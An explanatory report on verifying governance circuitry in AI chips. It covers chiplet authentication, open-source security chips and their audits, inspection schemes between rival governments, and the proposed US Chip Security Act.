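The company that packages the dies could undo these protections by leaving out the companion die, replacing it with a lookalike, or adding a third die that intercepts the signals. It could also divert some AI dies before pairing. Petrie and Aarne note that this would be harder if the guarantee processor were on the same die and therefore made with the same masks. *Lightweight Authenticated Integration and In-Field Secure Operation of System-in-Package* (Ewert, Neskovic et al., 2025) lists inauthentic and untraceable assembly among the main threats to chips made from several vendors' dies.

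Nabeel and colleagues require a trusted assembler and exclude physical attacks by the system's users. An accredited packaging company could do the assembly, but the AI chip's foundry would have to ship it bare dies. Other researchers try to reduce the trust placed in the assembler. *SAFE-SiP* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) checks each chiplet's identity through multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a result without revealing their inputs. The same researchers' next design, *AuthenTree* (2025), spreads the decision over several chiplets so that no single chiplet can approve a fake.

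Another approach uses the wires as a fingerprint. In MITRE's *Delay-based Physical Unclonable Functions for Chiplet Interconnects* (2026), a US patent, one chiplet prompts another to send a signal through the interposer and derives a signature from how the signal travels. Replacing a die or adding one in between should change the signature. *InterPUF* (2026), also by Tashdid and colleagues, sends signals along pairs of similar routes, and small manufacturing differences determine which arrives first.

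Such fingerprints normally need a trustworthy first measurement. If the assembler adds a die before anyone records the fingerprint, the tampered package becomes the reference. InterPUF partly addresses this by comparing routes within the same package, since an altered route should stand out from the others. An assembler that slowed every route equally might still go undetected.

| Design | Reported overhead | Evidence | Main limit |
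|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring interposer (Nabeel and colleagues) | 13% more power, 9% more logic area | Simulation and layout | Needs a trusted assembler |
| AuthenTree (Tashdid and colleagues) | Area from 0.48%, under 1 microsecond per check | Estimates for five benchmark systems | Does not look for Trojans |
| InterPUF (Tashdid and colleagues) | 0.23% of interposer area | Simulation | Needs trusted first measurements, does not look for Trojans |

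Industry is starting to standardize some of these functions. According to the UCIe Consortium, version 2.0 of UCIe, a standard for connecting chiplets, designates one element in each package to coordinate the others and act as the root of trust for managing them. A companion die could fill that role. *Security features for trusted electronics*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, describes plans by the institute and its partners to develop hardware trust anchors for chiplets as part of a European pilot production line.

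Inspectors can also check packages more easily than transistors. The connections in Nabeel and colleagues' layout are 5 micrometers wide, more than 60 times the finest detail that the best laboratory X-ray instrument described earlier can resolve. Inspectors could therefore use a faster, coarser X-ray machine to look for missing dies, extra dies and unexpected connections without opening the package. X-rays would not distinguish a genuine companion die from a lookalike, but a signature from a registered key would, provided that the companion generated the key after assembly and under the verifier's supervision. To detect diverted AI dies, the verifier would still have to compare registrations with production records.

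## Open-source security chips as auditable governance circuitry

People who do not trust each other all have to trust a companion die, so it helps if they can all read its design. Several projects already publish designs for security chips. Ansari notes that one proposal for a guarantee processor recommends open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra.

### Open designs and their status

OpenTitan has the clearest record of use. Google and its partners developed it, and the nonprofit lowRISC maintains it. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (March 2026) announced that Chromebooks with Earl Grey, the first OpenTitan chip, were on sale, and that Google expected the chip to be in its data centers later that year. According to lowRISC's *OpenTitan*, several Google products and services now use Earl Grey, but it is not available on the open market.

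Caliptra is a block that chipmakers build into larger data-center chips. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia founded the project in 2022. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a Microsoft post, reports broad adoption but does not name any products. According to CHIPS Alliance (2026), lowRISC, Google and Microsoft have expanded the tests for version 2.2, which is still in development.

| Design | Form | Process and foundry | Use in late 2026 |
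|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTitan Earl Grey | Separate chip | Node not given, produced by Nuvoton (Taiwan) | Chromebooks and other Google products |
| Caliptra | Block inside a larger chip | Each chipmaker chooses | Data-center chips, products not named |
| TROPIC01, Tropic Square (Czech Republic) | Separate chip | Not given | Cryptocurrency wallets |
| Baochip-1x, Andrew Huang | Separate chip | 22 nm, TSMC | Small numbers, on a $9.50 evaluation board |
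| HEP security module (Germany) | Separate chip | 130 nm, IHP | Research |

Tropic Square (2020) announced that it aimed to make a fully auditable chip. Co-founder Jan Pleskac told Open Source Security (2025) that its TROPIC01 chip does only the minimum needed to secure a larger system, which keeps it small enough to audit. Huang designed the Baochip-1x to be inspected with his infrared method, described earlier.

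The HEP project used open design software and had its chip made at IHP, the German research institute. ETH Zurich used the same production line for Basilisk, a 34-square-millimeter processor that can run Linux. Basilisk shows that open tools can handle designs much larger than a license-checking circuit, although it is not a security chip.

### From published code to a finished chip

Suppose a reader has confirmed that the published license check rejects forged signatures. The finished chip could still accept them, because every later step could introduce a change. An auditor would have to check each one:

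1. **Design code to netlist.** An equivalence checker, ideally from a different vendor than the software that produced the netlist, can prove that the two compute the same function.
2. **Cell library.** The auditor checks that the layout of each cell does what its name suggests, which takes one check per cell type.
3. **Netlist to layout file.** Software extracts the gates and connections from the layout and compares them with the netlist.
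4. **Layout file to masks and silicon.** Inspectors delayer sample chips and compare the images with the layout.

The table shows what outsiders can read without signing a confidentiality agreement.

| Link | OpenTitan | Caliptra | TROPIC01 | Baochip-1x | HEP and Basilisk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design code | Open, except analog and memory blocks | Open | Partly open | Mostly open | Open |
| Design tools | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Open |
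| Cell library | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Open |
| Layout file | Closed | Closed | Closed | Closed | Open |

None of these projects publishes its masks. Openness usually ends before the layout, as it does with the Baochip-1x. According to Crowd Supply's *Dabao Evaluation Board for Baochip-1x*, anyone can rebuild the chip's startup software from its source code and get exactly the same file. Nobody outside the project can reproduce the layout, because that requires TSMC's confidential cells. With an open process, an auditor can rerun the same tools on the same code and compare the resulting layout with the one sent to the foundry. The auditor would still need to trust the tools, but could read their code.

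Open code does not protect the later steps in producing a chip. Dorschel and colleagues designed their Trojan for Ibex, OpenTitan's processor. Their inspection method assumes that the design tools are trustworthy, so it would miss a backdoor that the tools added before the layout was final. Baker and colleagues say that matching a scanned layout to the original design code still needs research.

A closed link may still be checkable. If the foundry agreed, a chipmaker could let inspectors from both sides examine the confidential files at its offices, but independent experts could not repeat the check.

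### Why some blocks stay closed

A designer who uses OpenTitan still has to obtain a noise source, tamper sensors, memories and power circuits. According to lowRISC, the designs for these usually belong to foundries or other vendors, which keep them secret. Digital code reveals little about how a foundry makes transistors, but an analog layout gives their exact dimensions. Memory layouts are especially sensitive because foundries pack the cells more tightly than their ordinary design rules allow.

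The closed parts of the Baochip-1x include its internal bus, USB connection, clock generator and voltage regulators. In bunnie studios' *Baochip-1x*, Huang compares them to wires because data should pass through them unchanged. He acknowledges that they could still contain a backdoor. The comparison is also less reassuring for governance circuitry, which needs a noise source and may limit the chip's speed by controlling the clock.

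An open process kit removes much of this secrecy. IHP publishes the design rules, transistor models and cell layouts for a 130-nanometer process, so a designer can publish everything up to the layout file, including analog circuits. A complete security chip would also need an openly designed memory to hold its keys when the power is off.

Huang expects fully open chips to need more than a decade to compete economically. But a companion die only has to check a signature every few hours, and a 130-nanometer chip is fast enough for that.

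### What outsiders have found

*Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin et al., 2026) reports the largest recent search of open security designs. Some AI agents looked for flaws in the code of Caliptra, OpenTitan and OpenPRoT (an open firmware project), another tried to refute their findings, and another wrote tests to reproduce those that remained. The projects' maintainers confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown security bugs, although 37 came from repeated scans of the same firmware and may include duplicates.

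Five of the bugs were in Earl Grey's hardware design code. Scanning that code cost $146 and produced no false alarms. MacDonald and colleagues are withholding the details while the projects prepare fixes. The fixes will not remove any of these flaws from chips already made.

The total of 64 is weak evidence of how many attacks would work, because a finding counted if the code lacked a required layer of protection, even if nobody had demonstrated an attack. When more than one maintainer reviewed a finding, as happened with 56 of them, the reviewers agreed only about half the time, and the researchers settled the disputes.

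The same paper lists 34 security bugs in Caliptra firmware released in March 2026, which the developers fixed between April and late October. Five of the bugs had public security advisories. The bugs remained even though the firmware had been published, carefully tested and put through Caliptra's normal review.

Outsiders have also examined Caliptra's accelerator for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist future quantum computers. The accelerator protects some calculations from power analysis by splitting secrets into random parts, and others by shuffling the order of operations. *The 1-Bit Barrier is Universal* (2026) describes a power-analysis result against the first release and a separate code review that found its protection incomplete. Iskander and Kirah (2026), in *Partial Number Theoretic Transform Masking in Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC) Hardware*, found that the shuffling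 has only 64 possible orders per layer, but they did not recover a key. Public audits can also be wrong. The third version of Iskander and Kirah's paper withdraws many earlier claims and changes the result of one leakage test from a pass to a fail.

A reader of Huang's blog found a weakness in the Baochip-1x only after the chip was manufactured. In the published code, one encryption circuit splits secrets into two random parts, using a method that researchers had shown by 2005 to leak information. Signals reach the gates at slightly different times, which causes brief extra switching that can reveal the secret. The circuit came from CrossBar, which shares the chip with Huang. In *Response to Recent Commentary on the CrossBar SPU*, CrossBar's chief executive, Davis (2026), agreed that stronger protection would be better, but said that no current application uses the circuit and that nobody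 has demonstrated an attack.

The projects do a lot of checking themselves. Google reports that more than 40,000 tests run on OpenTitan every night and cover over 90 percent of its code and planned functions. Caliptra hires outside firms for formal verification, in which software proves that a stated property holds in every state the circuit can reach. For the license check, one property might be that the throttle never opens without a valid signature. A proof would cover even the rare triggers that random testing misses, but it would not reveal problems that nobody had thought to state as properties.

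Fraunhofer AISEC's *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation* describes using lasers, electromagnetic pulses and power measurements to test manufactured chips. The tests led to several hardening measures, according to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*. The institute has not published how many flaws it found, but it helped develop an open catalog of the tests, so a rival government's laboratory could repeat them on its own samples.

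These cases show that outsiders find real flaws when they can read a design. Nobody appears to have searched comparable open and closed chips with the same effort, so the cases do not show that open chips have fewer flaws.

### Attackers read the same code

Attackers can run the same AI agents on the same code for the same $146, and MacDonald and colleagues have published their software. Huang writes that security certification can even penalize openness, because evaluators may score a chip lower if public code makes a flaw easier to find and exploit.

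Developers can repair a firmware flaw after release, but a hardware flaw gives attackers a lasting advantage. Designers of governance circuitry should therefore publish the hardware code and have it searched repeatedly for flaws before they order masks.

One scan would not be enough. Across five scans of Caliptra's runtime firmware with the same AI model, MacDonald and colleagues counted 25 distinct issues, of which 16 appeared in only one scan and five in exactly two. Ecologists use a formula to estimate how many species a series of surveys has missed, and it can give a rough answer here too:

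N = S + ((m − 1) / m) × a² / (2b)

where S is the number of issues found, m is the number of scans, and a and b are the numbers of issues that appeared in exactly one and exactly two scans. The result is about 45, so roughly 20 issues that this method could find would still be missing after five scans. The estimate is approximate because the researchers matched issues by their location in the code and had not confirmed all of them. A different model or a human expert could find others.

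Some protections work even if the attacker knows about them. OpenTitan's startup code stores "true" and "false" as two numbers that differ in eight binary digits, instead of as 1 and 0. An attacker who has read the code still has to flip those eight digits to turn one into the other.

Keeping the code secret would also add little security in an agreement between rival governments, because both would need to see it, and they are the most capable potential attackers.

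### A genuine block that controls nothing

Even a perfect copy of Caliptra on an AI chip could be a decoy of the kind described earlier, with no control over the accelerator.

The Baochip-1x is an example of a chip with inactive circuits. It is made with the same masks as CrossBar's own security chip. Fuses set during testing turn off CrossBar's features on the chips Huang sells. Crowd Supply calls the disabled circuits "dead silicon". An inspector could not tell from photographs of the gates which circuits the fuses had turned off.

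The audit therefore has to extend beyond the security block:

- Trace the wires from the license check to the throttle, in both the netlist and the sample chips.
- List everything else that can affect the throttle, including fuses, test modes, debugging ports and firmware commands.
- Confirm that the accelerator has no other source of clock signals or data.
- On working chips, let a license expire and check that the accelerator slows down.

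Formal verification could cover much of the second and third steps, but it would need the netlist of the surrounding circuits, which the chipmaker may consider a trade secret. The chipmaker could limit the disclosure with an interlock like the one Petrie and Aarne propose, putting the throttle and all of the accelerator's clock and data inputs in one small block that inspectors could study in full.

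Mistakes are also common where a security block connects to the rest of the chip. Caliptra's firmware once accepted certain commands without checking whether the sender had permission, which could let an unprivileged part of the chip read or change memory it should not reach. Of the 34 known Caliptra bugs, 15 involved missing permission checks, faulty authentication or signature checks, or data that could change between being checked and being used.

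OpenTitan has a further complication, because it is designed to let a new owner take control of the chip and install their own firmware. Licensing functions would therefore have to be in the hardware or in the early startup code that the owner cannot replace. Designers would also have to add the meter and throttle, since OpenTitan and Caliptra mainly provide secure startup, key storage and signatures.

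### Fitting the block into mature-node chips

Caliptra 2.1 has 1,640,145 logic gates, according to Bryankel, or about 180 times as many as the signature checker in the running example. The area estimates in the table cover only the logic, not memories or extra space for wiring.

| Process node | Area of a simple gate | 9,000-gate signature checker | Caliptra 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | About 0.5 μm² | 0.005 mm² | 0.8 mm² |
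| 65 nm | About 1.5 μm² | 0.014 mm² | 2.5 mm² |
| 130 nm | About 6 μm² | 0.054 mm² | 10 mm² |

On a 100-square-millimeter AI chip, Caliptra's logic would take up about 1 percent of the area at 28 nanometers but 10 percent at 130. About 62 percent of its gates are for cryptographic accelerators and key handling. A governance version could be smaller by leaving out some of these, such as those used to encrypt storage drives. Without such cuts, Caliptra would not fit on the one-square-millimeter companion die considered earlier for 65 nanometers.

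Extra logic costs little if a chip has room for it. CrossBar estimated that adding a second processor core would cost "a couple of pennies in die size". Huang's core went into unused space on CrossBar's chip, so he did not need his own mask set. A governance block could similarly use spare space on an AI chip, although the chipmaker could then disable it with a fuse.

Porting the block to each foundry's process would be harder than finding room for it. Software can convert the digital code to a new cell library, but engineers then have to check the timing and make sure the software has not simplified away deliberately redundant protections. Other parts need more work:

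- **Memory.** Earl Grey has about one megabyte of flash, which many processes do not offer. Its successor uses resistive memory instead of flash and fuses, to suit newer processes, according to OpenTitan.
- **Analog circuits.** The noise source and glitch detectors depend on how a particular process makes transistors, so engineers have to redesign and measure them each time.
- **Side-channel protection.** Davis estimates that a gate on CrossBar's 22-nanometer chip uses about 300 times less energy per switch than one at 250 nanometers. Older processes therefore tend to leak stronger signals, and protection that works at 22 nanometers may not be enough at 130.

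lowRISC sells porting to other processes and foundries as a service. Pavona, an open library of security blocks, could reduce the work. The standards body GlobalPlatform (2026) launched it in May with members that include a supplier of analog circuits adaptable to different processes and a maker of secure flash chips that work alongside a chip made on any process. An external flash chip would avoid the memory problem but expose its connections to tampering. Most of Pavona's publicity concerns a 3-nanometer design, but CrossBar (2026) says it also includes designs already proven in silicon at 40 nanometers.

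Supporting two processes at each of 20 foundries would require 40 ports. If each port needed one full mask set at the 2017 price for 65 nanometers, the masks would cost $28 million. Governments could afford that, and shared wafer runs would make the test chips cheaper. It would be harder to find enough specialists to evaluate 40 versions, each with its own memories, analog circuits and cell library. Every foundry would also have to cooperate, including those in countries that oppose the controls.

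A more practical plan would be to build the block into larger digital chips, where it takes up little space, on a few common 28-nanometer processes. This would suit digital neuromorphic chips and the control chips of photonic processors. A companion die could serve small analog chips and chips from foundries that refuse to cooperate. Its design would need to be ported to only one manufacturing process and would need only one main security evaluation, but each AI chip would still need an audit of how the die controls it.

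## What experts and policymakers propose for rivals who distrust each other's chips

Rival governments may not agree on who should audit how a security die controls an AI chip. Several research groups have proposed ways around this, but nobody has built the systems they describe, so their proposals rest on informed judgment rather than test results.

### Disclosed designs, teardowns and watched factories

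Baker and colleagues describe six ways for states to check each other's use of large AI data centers. One relies on security features built into AI chips, and the other five use network monitors, physical sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. The researchers drew on published research, their own analysis and 18 interviews with unnamed experts.

In their view, built-in features would show most clearly what a chip is doing, but they face "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges". One is that the verifier may trust neither the chip's designer nor its manufacturer, especially in an agreement between the United States and China. Experts in six of the interviews recommended reserving part of the chip for security functions alone. One of them added that researchers had broken such modules whenever they got hold of one. That claim is hard to check, since laboratories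 seldom publish failed attempts to break them.

Baker and colleagues estimate that a mistake that required replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Replacing the same number of $300 mature-node chips would cost $1.2 billion, though they would do far less computing.

Baker and colleagues propose that an untrusted chipmaker disclose the relevant parts of its design. Inspectors would then take apart a random sample of chips, watch the manufacturing, or both. Experts would also search the disclosed design for backdoors and flaws. Baker and colleagues rate most of these hardware steps as technically ambitious.

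Teardowns might take too long to catch a Trojan in time, so the study suggests delayering several copies of the chip at once, each down to a different layer. Suppose an analog AI chip has 10 square millimeters of digital logic in ten layers. If every layer took as long to photograph as the transistors did in the 40-nanometer experiment described earlier, one microscope would need about seven months. Ten microscopes with ten copies would need three weeks. However, each copy would reveal only one of its layers. This is enough to find a change in the masks, which appears in every chip, but it could easily miss a change to a single chip.

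Companies may object that disclosure gives away trade secrets. Baker and colleagues answer that disclosure would give customers more confidence in the product, and that thieves have reportedly already stolen much of the leading chipmakers' intellectual property. The argument about theft would do little to reassure an analog or photonic startup whose designs are still secret.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes one way to monitor a chip factory. An international body would lock the manufacturing machines to one approved design, and making anything else would require authorization from its representative. Security cameras would cover the production line, and outside researchers could obtain randomly selected chips to attack. To insert a backdoor, a cheater would have to compromise several machines unnoticed, alter certain batches,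 and rig the random selection so that those batches went to a testing site it controlled. The final inspection would then also have to miss the change.

This would not suit an ordinary mature-node foundry, which makes many customers' chips on the same machines and would need approval every time it switched products. It would work much better for a companion die. Ten million of the small dies considered earlier would need only about 200 wafers, so overseers could follow a single production run from start to finish.

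### Neutral inspectors and levels of assurance

In their University of Oxford paper, Ilhan and colleagues propose that neutral third parties check the chips, with the strictest checks for the most critical ones. Foundries and chipmakers would share production data through methods that protect confidential information.

A neutral inspector would be easier to find for mature-node chips than for the most advanced ones. Electron microscopes that can photograph 40-nanometer logic are common in universities and industry, so a laboratory in a country outside the dispute could inspect the chips. Each government would still have to believe that the other had not bribed or infiltrated the laboratory.

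Tiered assurance would save a lot of inspection, but it could lead to too little inspection of chips used in large numbers. A cheap analog chip would probably get a low level of assurance because it does little computing on its own, even though an owner could buy 100,000 of them. Regulators would therefore have to base the level on the total computing power of all the chips in use that share a design, and raise it as sales grew.

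### Evidence of tampering

Ansari wants governance hardware to reveal tampering and compares this goal to the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors put seals and cameras on nuclear material. Inspectors can see from a broken seal that someone opened a container, even though the seal does not prevent anyone from opening it.

This standard works differently for the three kinds of adversary that Ansari distinguishes:

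- **Companies** want to keep their licenses and their access to new chips, so a visible sign of tampering could cost them more than they gained.
- **Well-resourced groups outside government** may never let an inspector in, and then nobody would see the broken seal.
- **Governments** can defeat the strongest protections, but they have a reason to avoid leaving traces for as long as they want the agreement to last.

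The approach therefore depends on regular inspections. It also fails against attacks that leave no trace, such as the interception of memory traffic described earlier.

Ansari rated 20 governance mechanisms by how ready they are for use. Regulators could already use cloud companies' billing records. On-chip metering, which the license check needs, still requires research, and Ansari found no working prototypes. In general, the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least ready.

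### Relying only on one's own chips

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, avoids the need for any chip that both sides trust. Each government would rely only on processors made in its own country, and would treat all others as untrusted even after inspecting them. The system would work as follows:

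1. Small devices on a data center's network cables compute hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short number that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data. Both sides receive the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.
2. The verifier later picks some hashes at random. The owner has to supply the matching data to an isolated room inside the data center.
3. Each side's own computers in that room repeat the AI computation and check the result. The room releases a verdict only if both sides' computers agree.

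Both sides would only have to trust simple parts without digital logic, such as the fused glass fibers that copy an optical signal. An inspector can check these with a microscope.

Cankaya points to nuclear arms control, where researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust. They succeeded only with extremely simple chips, and one review found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities". Cankaya's draft also describes dopant-level Trojans as nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. That overstates the difficulty on older processes, since Sugawara and colleagues saw changes in doping on a 180-nanometer chip. The arms-control record is strong evidence against trusting a large foreign processor, but weaker evidence against trusting a 9,000-gate signature checker made at 65 nanometers, which is closer to the simple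 chips that worked.

The system does not have to be perfect, because Cankaya assumes that a cheating government wants to stay hidden. Such a government has no reason to cheat if

q × L > G

where q is the chance of getting caught, L is what the government would lose if caught, and G is what it would gain by cheating. Repeated cheating raises q quickly, by the same arithmetic as in the sampling of chips. A foundry that inserts a Trojan takes most of its risk only once, when it alters the masks.

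Analog chips fit this system poorly. The checking computers would have to allow for the normal variation in analog results, and an owner could use that tolerance to hide small changes to a model. The system also needs a guarded data center with known network connections, but many neuromorphic chips go into small devices. The system can only report a violation, because it has no throttle to slow the chip.

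### Where the proposals disagree

| Proposal | Whom or what each side relies on | Does it need few foundries? | Main difficulty with mature-node AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues, on-chip approach | Inspectors who compare sampled chips with disclosed designs | No, but fewer factories would be easier to watch | Each design and foundry needs its own inspection |
| Ilhan and colleagues | Neutral inspectors | No, they see concentration as an obstacle | Cheap chips may get little scrutiny |
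| Ansari | Inspections that look for tampering | Yes, to get the mechanisms into chips | Production is already spread out |
| Cankaya | Each side's own processors | No | Analog results vary, and there is no throttle |

Experts disagree most deeply about whether inspection can ever justify trusting a rival's chip. Baker and colleagues think it might, after a major effort, and Ilhan and colleagues want to make trust in hardware measurable. Cankaya recommends that researchers give the goal very low priority. Their short-term views are closer, because Baker and colleagues also expect that separate monitoring devices could be added to existing AI chips and would be easier to secure.

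Ansari argues that concentrated manufacturing makes hardware governance possible and that this opportunity is disappearing, while Ilhan and colleagues list concentration among the reasons that chips are hard to verify. Both can be right, since a few dominant foundries are easier to regulate but leave a buyer with fewer alternatives and fewer chips from other sources to compare. Cankaya's system could benefit from the spread of mature-node foundries, because its most security-critical processors are meant to be very simple and more countries could then make their own.

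### A joint scheme for a Chinese-made analog chip

None of these proposals covers an analog chip from a Chinese foundry, but parts of them can be combined. Suppose a Chinese company makes such a chip at 40 nanometers, and China and the United States have agreed that it will carry the signing circuit, license check, meter and throttle from the running example.

Engineers from both countries write the governance logic and publish it. The chipmaker then adds it to the chip. Before ordering masks, the chipmaker gives both governments a hash of the layout file so that it cannot substitute another file later. Inspectors receive the netlist of the digital part and a reduced layout file, but they can study the analog layout only at the chipmaker's offices.

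To sample a chip, each government secretly picks a number and sends the other a hash of it, with random data mixed in so that nobody can guess the number. Then both reveal their numbers and add them to select a chip. With 100,000 chips on the list, 73,512 and 41,208 add up to 114,720, which wraps around to chip 14,720. If either government picks at random, the other cannot influence the result.

**Imaging.** The chipmaker erases the weights on the sampled chips. Technicians from both countries then photograph the chips together at a site in China, using an American microscope that Chinese technicians have searched for hidden storage. Baker and colleagues note that host countries have escorted arms-control inspectors for decades.

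Each chip generates its own signing key after packaging, while both sides watch, and only the public key leaves the chip. Licenses are harder to agree on because if the United States signs them, it can slow every chip by refusing to sign. Baker and colleagues suggest instead that a few chips in the owner's country approve the licenses while the verifier monitors all communication with those chips, so that the verifier knows about every license but cannot block any.

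Both sides could still cheat:

| Step | What the Chinese side could do | What the American side could do |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Leave a path around the throttle in the analog part | Find a flaw in the shared logic and keep it secret |
| Sampling | Leave some chips off the list | Swap a sampled chip for an altered one and accuse China of cheating |
| Imaging | Make changes that the images miss, such as swaps between look-alike cells | Use the images to copy the analog design |
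| Keys | Weaken the noise source so that it can guess the keys | Withhold licenses, if it signs them |

Some of these problems have partial solutions. Both sides could seal each sampled chip when they collect it and keep a second chip from the same wafer, which would make a false accusation harder. Each side could also add its own random data to the key, which would protect the key against a weak noise source as long as neither side learned the other's contribution.

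The most serious gap is that inspectors can only image chips they know about. The chipmaker could have another foundry make the same chip without the license check, and the United States would have to look for those chips through production records, whistleblowers and intelligence.

The two governments would also need to agree on how to interpret a mismatch between a chip and its layout file. The inspection experiment described earlier produced hundreds of false alarms, and foundries sometimes change masks for ordinary reasons, such as reducing defects. Cankaya warns that an agreement could collapse if every technical error counts as cheating, but that a cheater could also blame a real violation on a malfunction. Inspectors could image a second chip from a different wafer. If the same cell differs from the layout file in both chips, dust is an unlikely cause, and the foundry would have to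 explain the difference.

### The H20 dispute

The Chinese regulator showed the same distrust from the buyer's side when it questioned Nvidia in July 2025, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia denied that the H20 had a backdoor, but neither side published technical evidence that would settle the matter. In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.

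Nvidia could not have proved its claim with a statement, because a buyer can't confirm that a chip lacks a hidden function without studying its design. The remedies Baker and colleagues propose would require Nvidia to show Chinese inspectors the relevant parts of that design. American export controls cover technology for advanced chips, so the company would probably need a license to do this. A published governance circuit on a mature-node chip would raise fewer of these problems, although the buyer would still want to examine the rest of the chip.

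### The Chip Security Act

The lawmakers' main proposal is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. In July, senators expected to add it, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act to the annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Beijing condemned the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

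In early December 2026, the act was close to becoming law. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a December 3 report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had backed a set of chip bills for the package. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), he was the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed. Congress was expected to release the final text within days, so the details could still change.

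*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which a Michigan congressman offered in June for the House version of the defense bill, has the fullest recent wording. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted them. The mechanism could be an on-site audit, a statement from a trusted company, or a location check of the kind described earlier. The amendment does not direct the department to require kill switches or location checks that need physical changes to the chip.

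The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not put this in writing or respond to requests for comment. Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March version describes the audits only as "periodic", and that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence.

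**Mature-node chips** would mostly fall outside the act. The amendment covers products in certain export-control categories, or similar ones, and only if companies design or market them for data centers. The main category depends on performance and has no limit on the process node. Under the Commerce Department's 2023 rules, a chip's score is

score = trillions of operations per second × number of bits per operation

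and a score of 4,800 is enough to put a chip in the category. A chip that works with 8-bit numbers would need 600 trillion operations per second. Mythic advertised its 40-nanometer analog chip at up to 25 trillion, which gives a score of 200. A large photonic processor might reach the threshold one day, and the department could try to use the words "functionally equivalent" to include others. Chips for cameras, sensors and other small devices would remain exempt however many a buyer bought.

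The act would be harder to apply to foreign-made chips. It would cover exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. American export law already covers some foreign products that contain American parts or depend on American technology, so making a chip abroad does not automatically exempt it. But the United States has little power to enforce such a rule on a Chinese chip sold inside China. To address this problem, Huizenga's amendment would let the Commerce Department waive the requirements if they burdened American companies too heavily while many foreign chips escaped them.

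The amendment would impose duties on foundries only if they also designed the chips, so it would not require any foundry to show that a chip matches its layout file. Two years after enactment, the department would have to study ways to prevent tampering and estimate what it would cost to defeat them at scale. It could then require better mechanisms, but only for the data-center chips the act covers.
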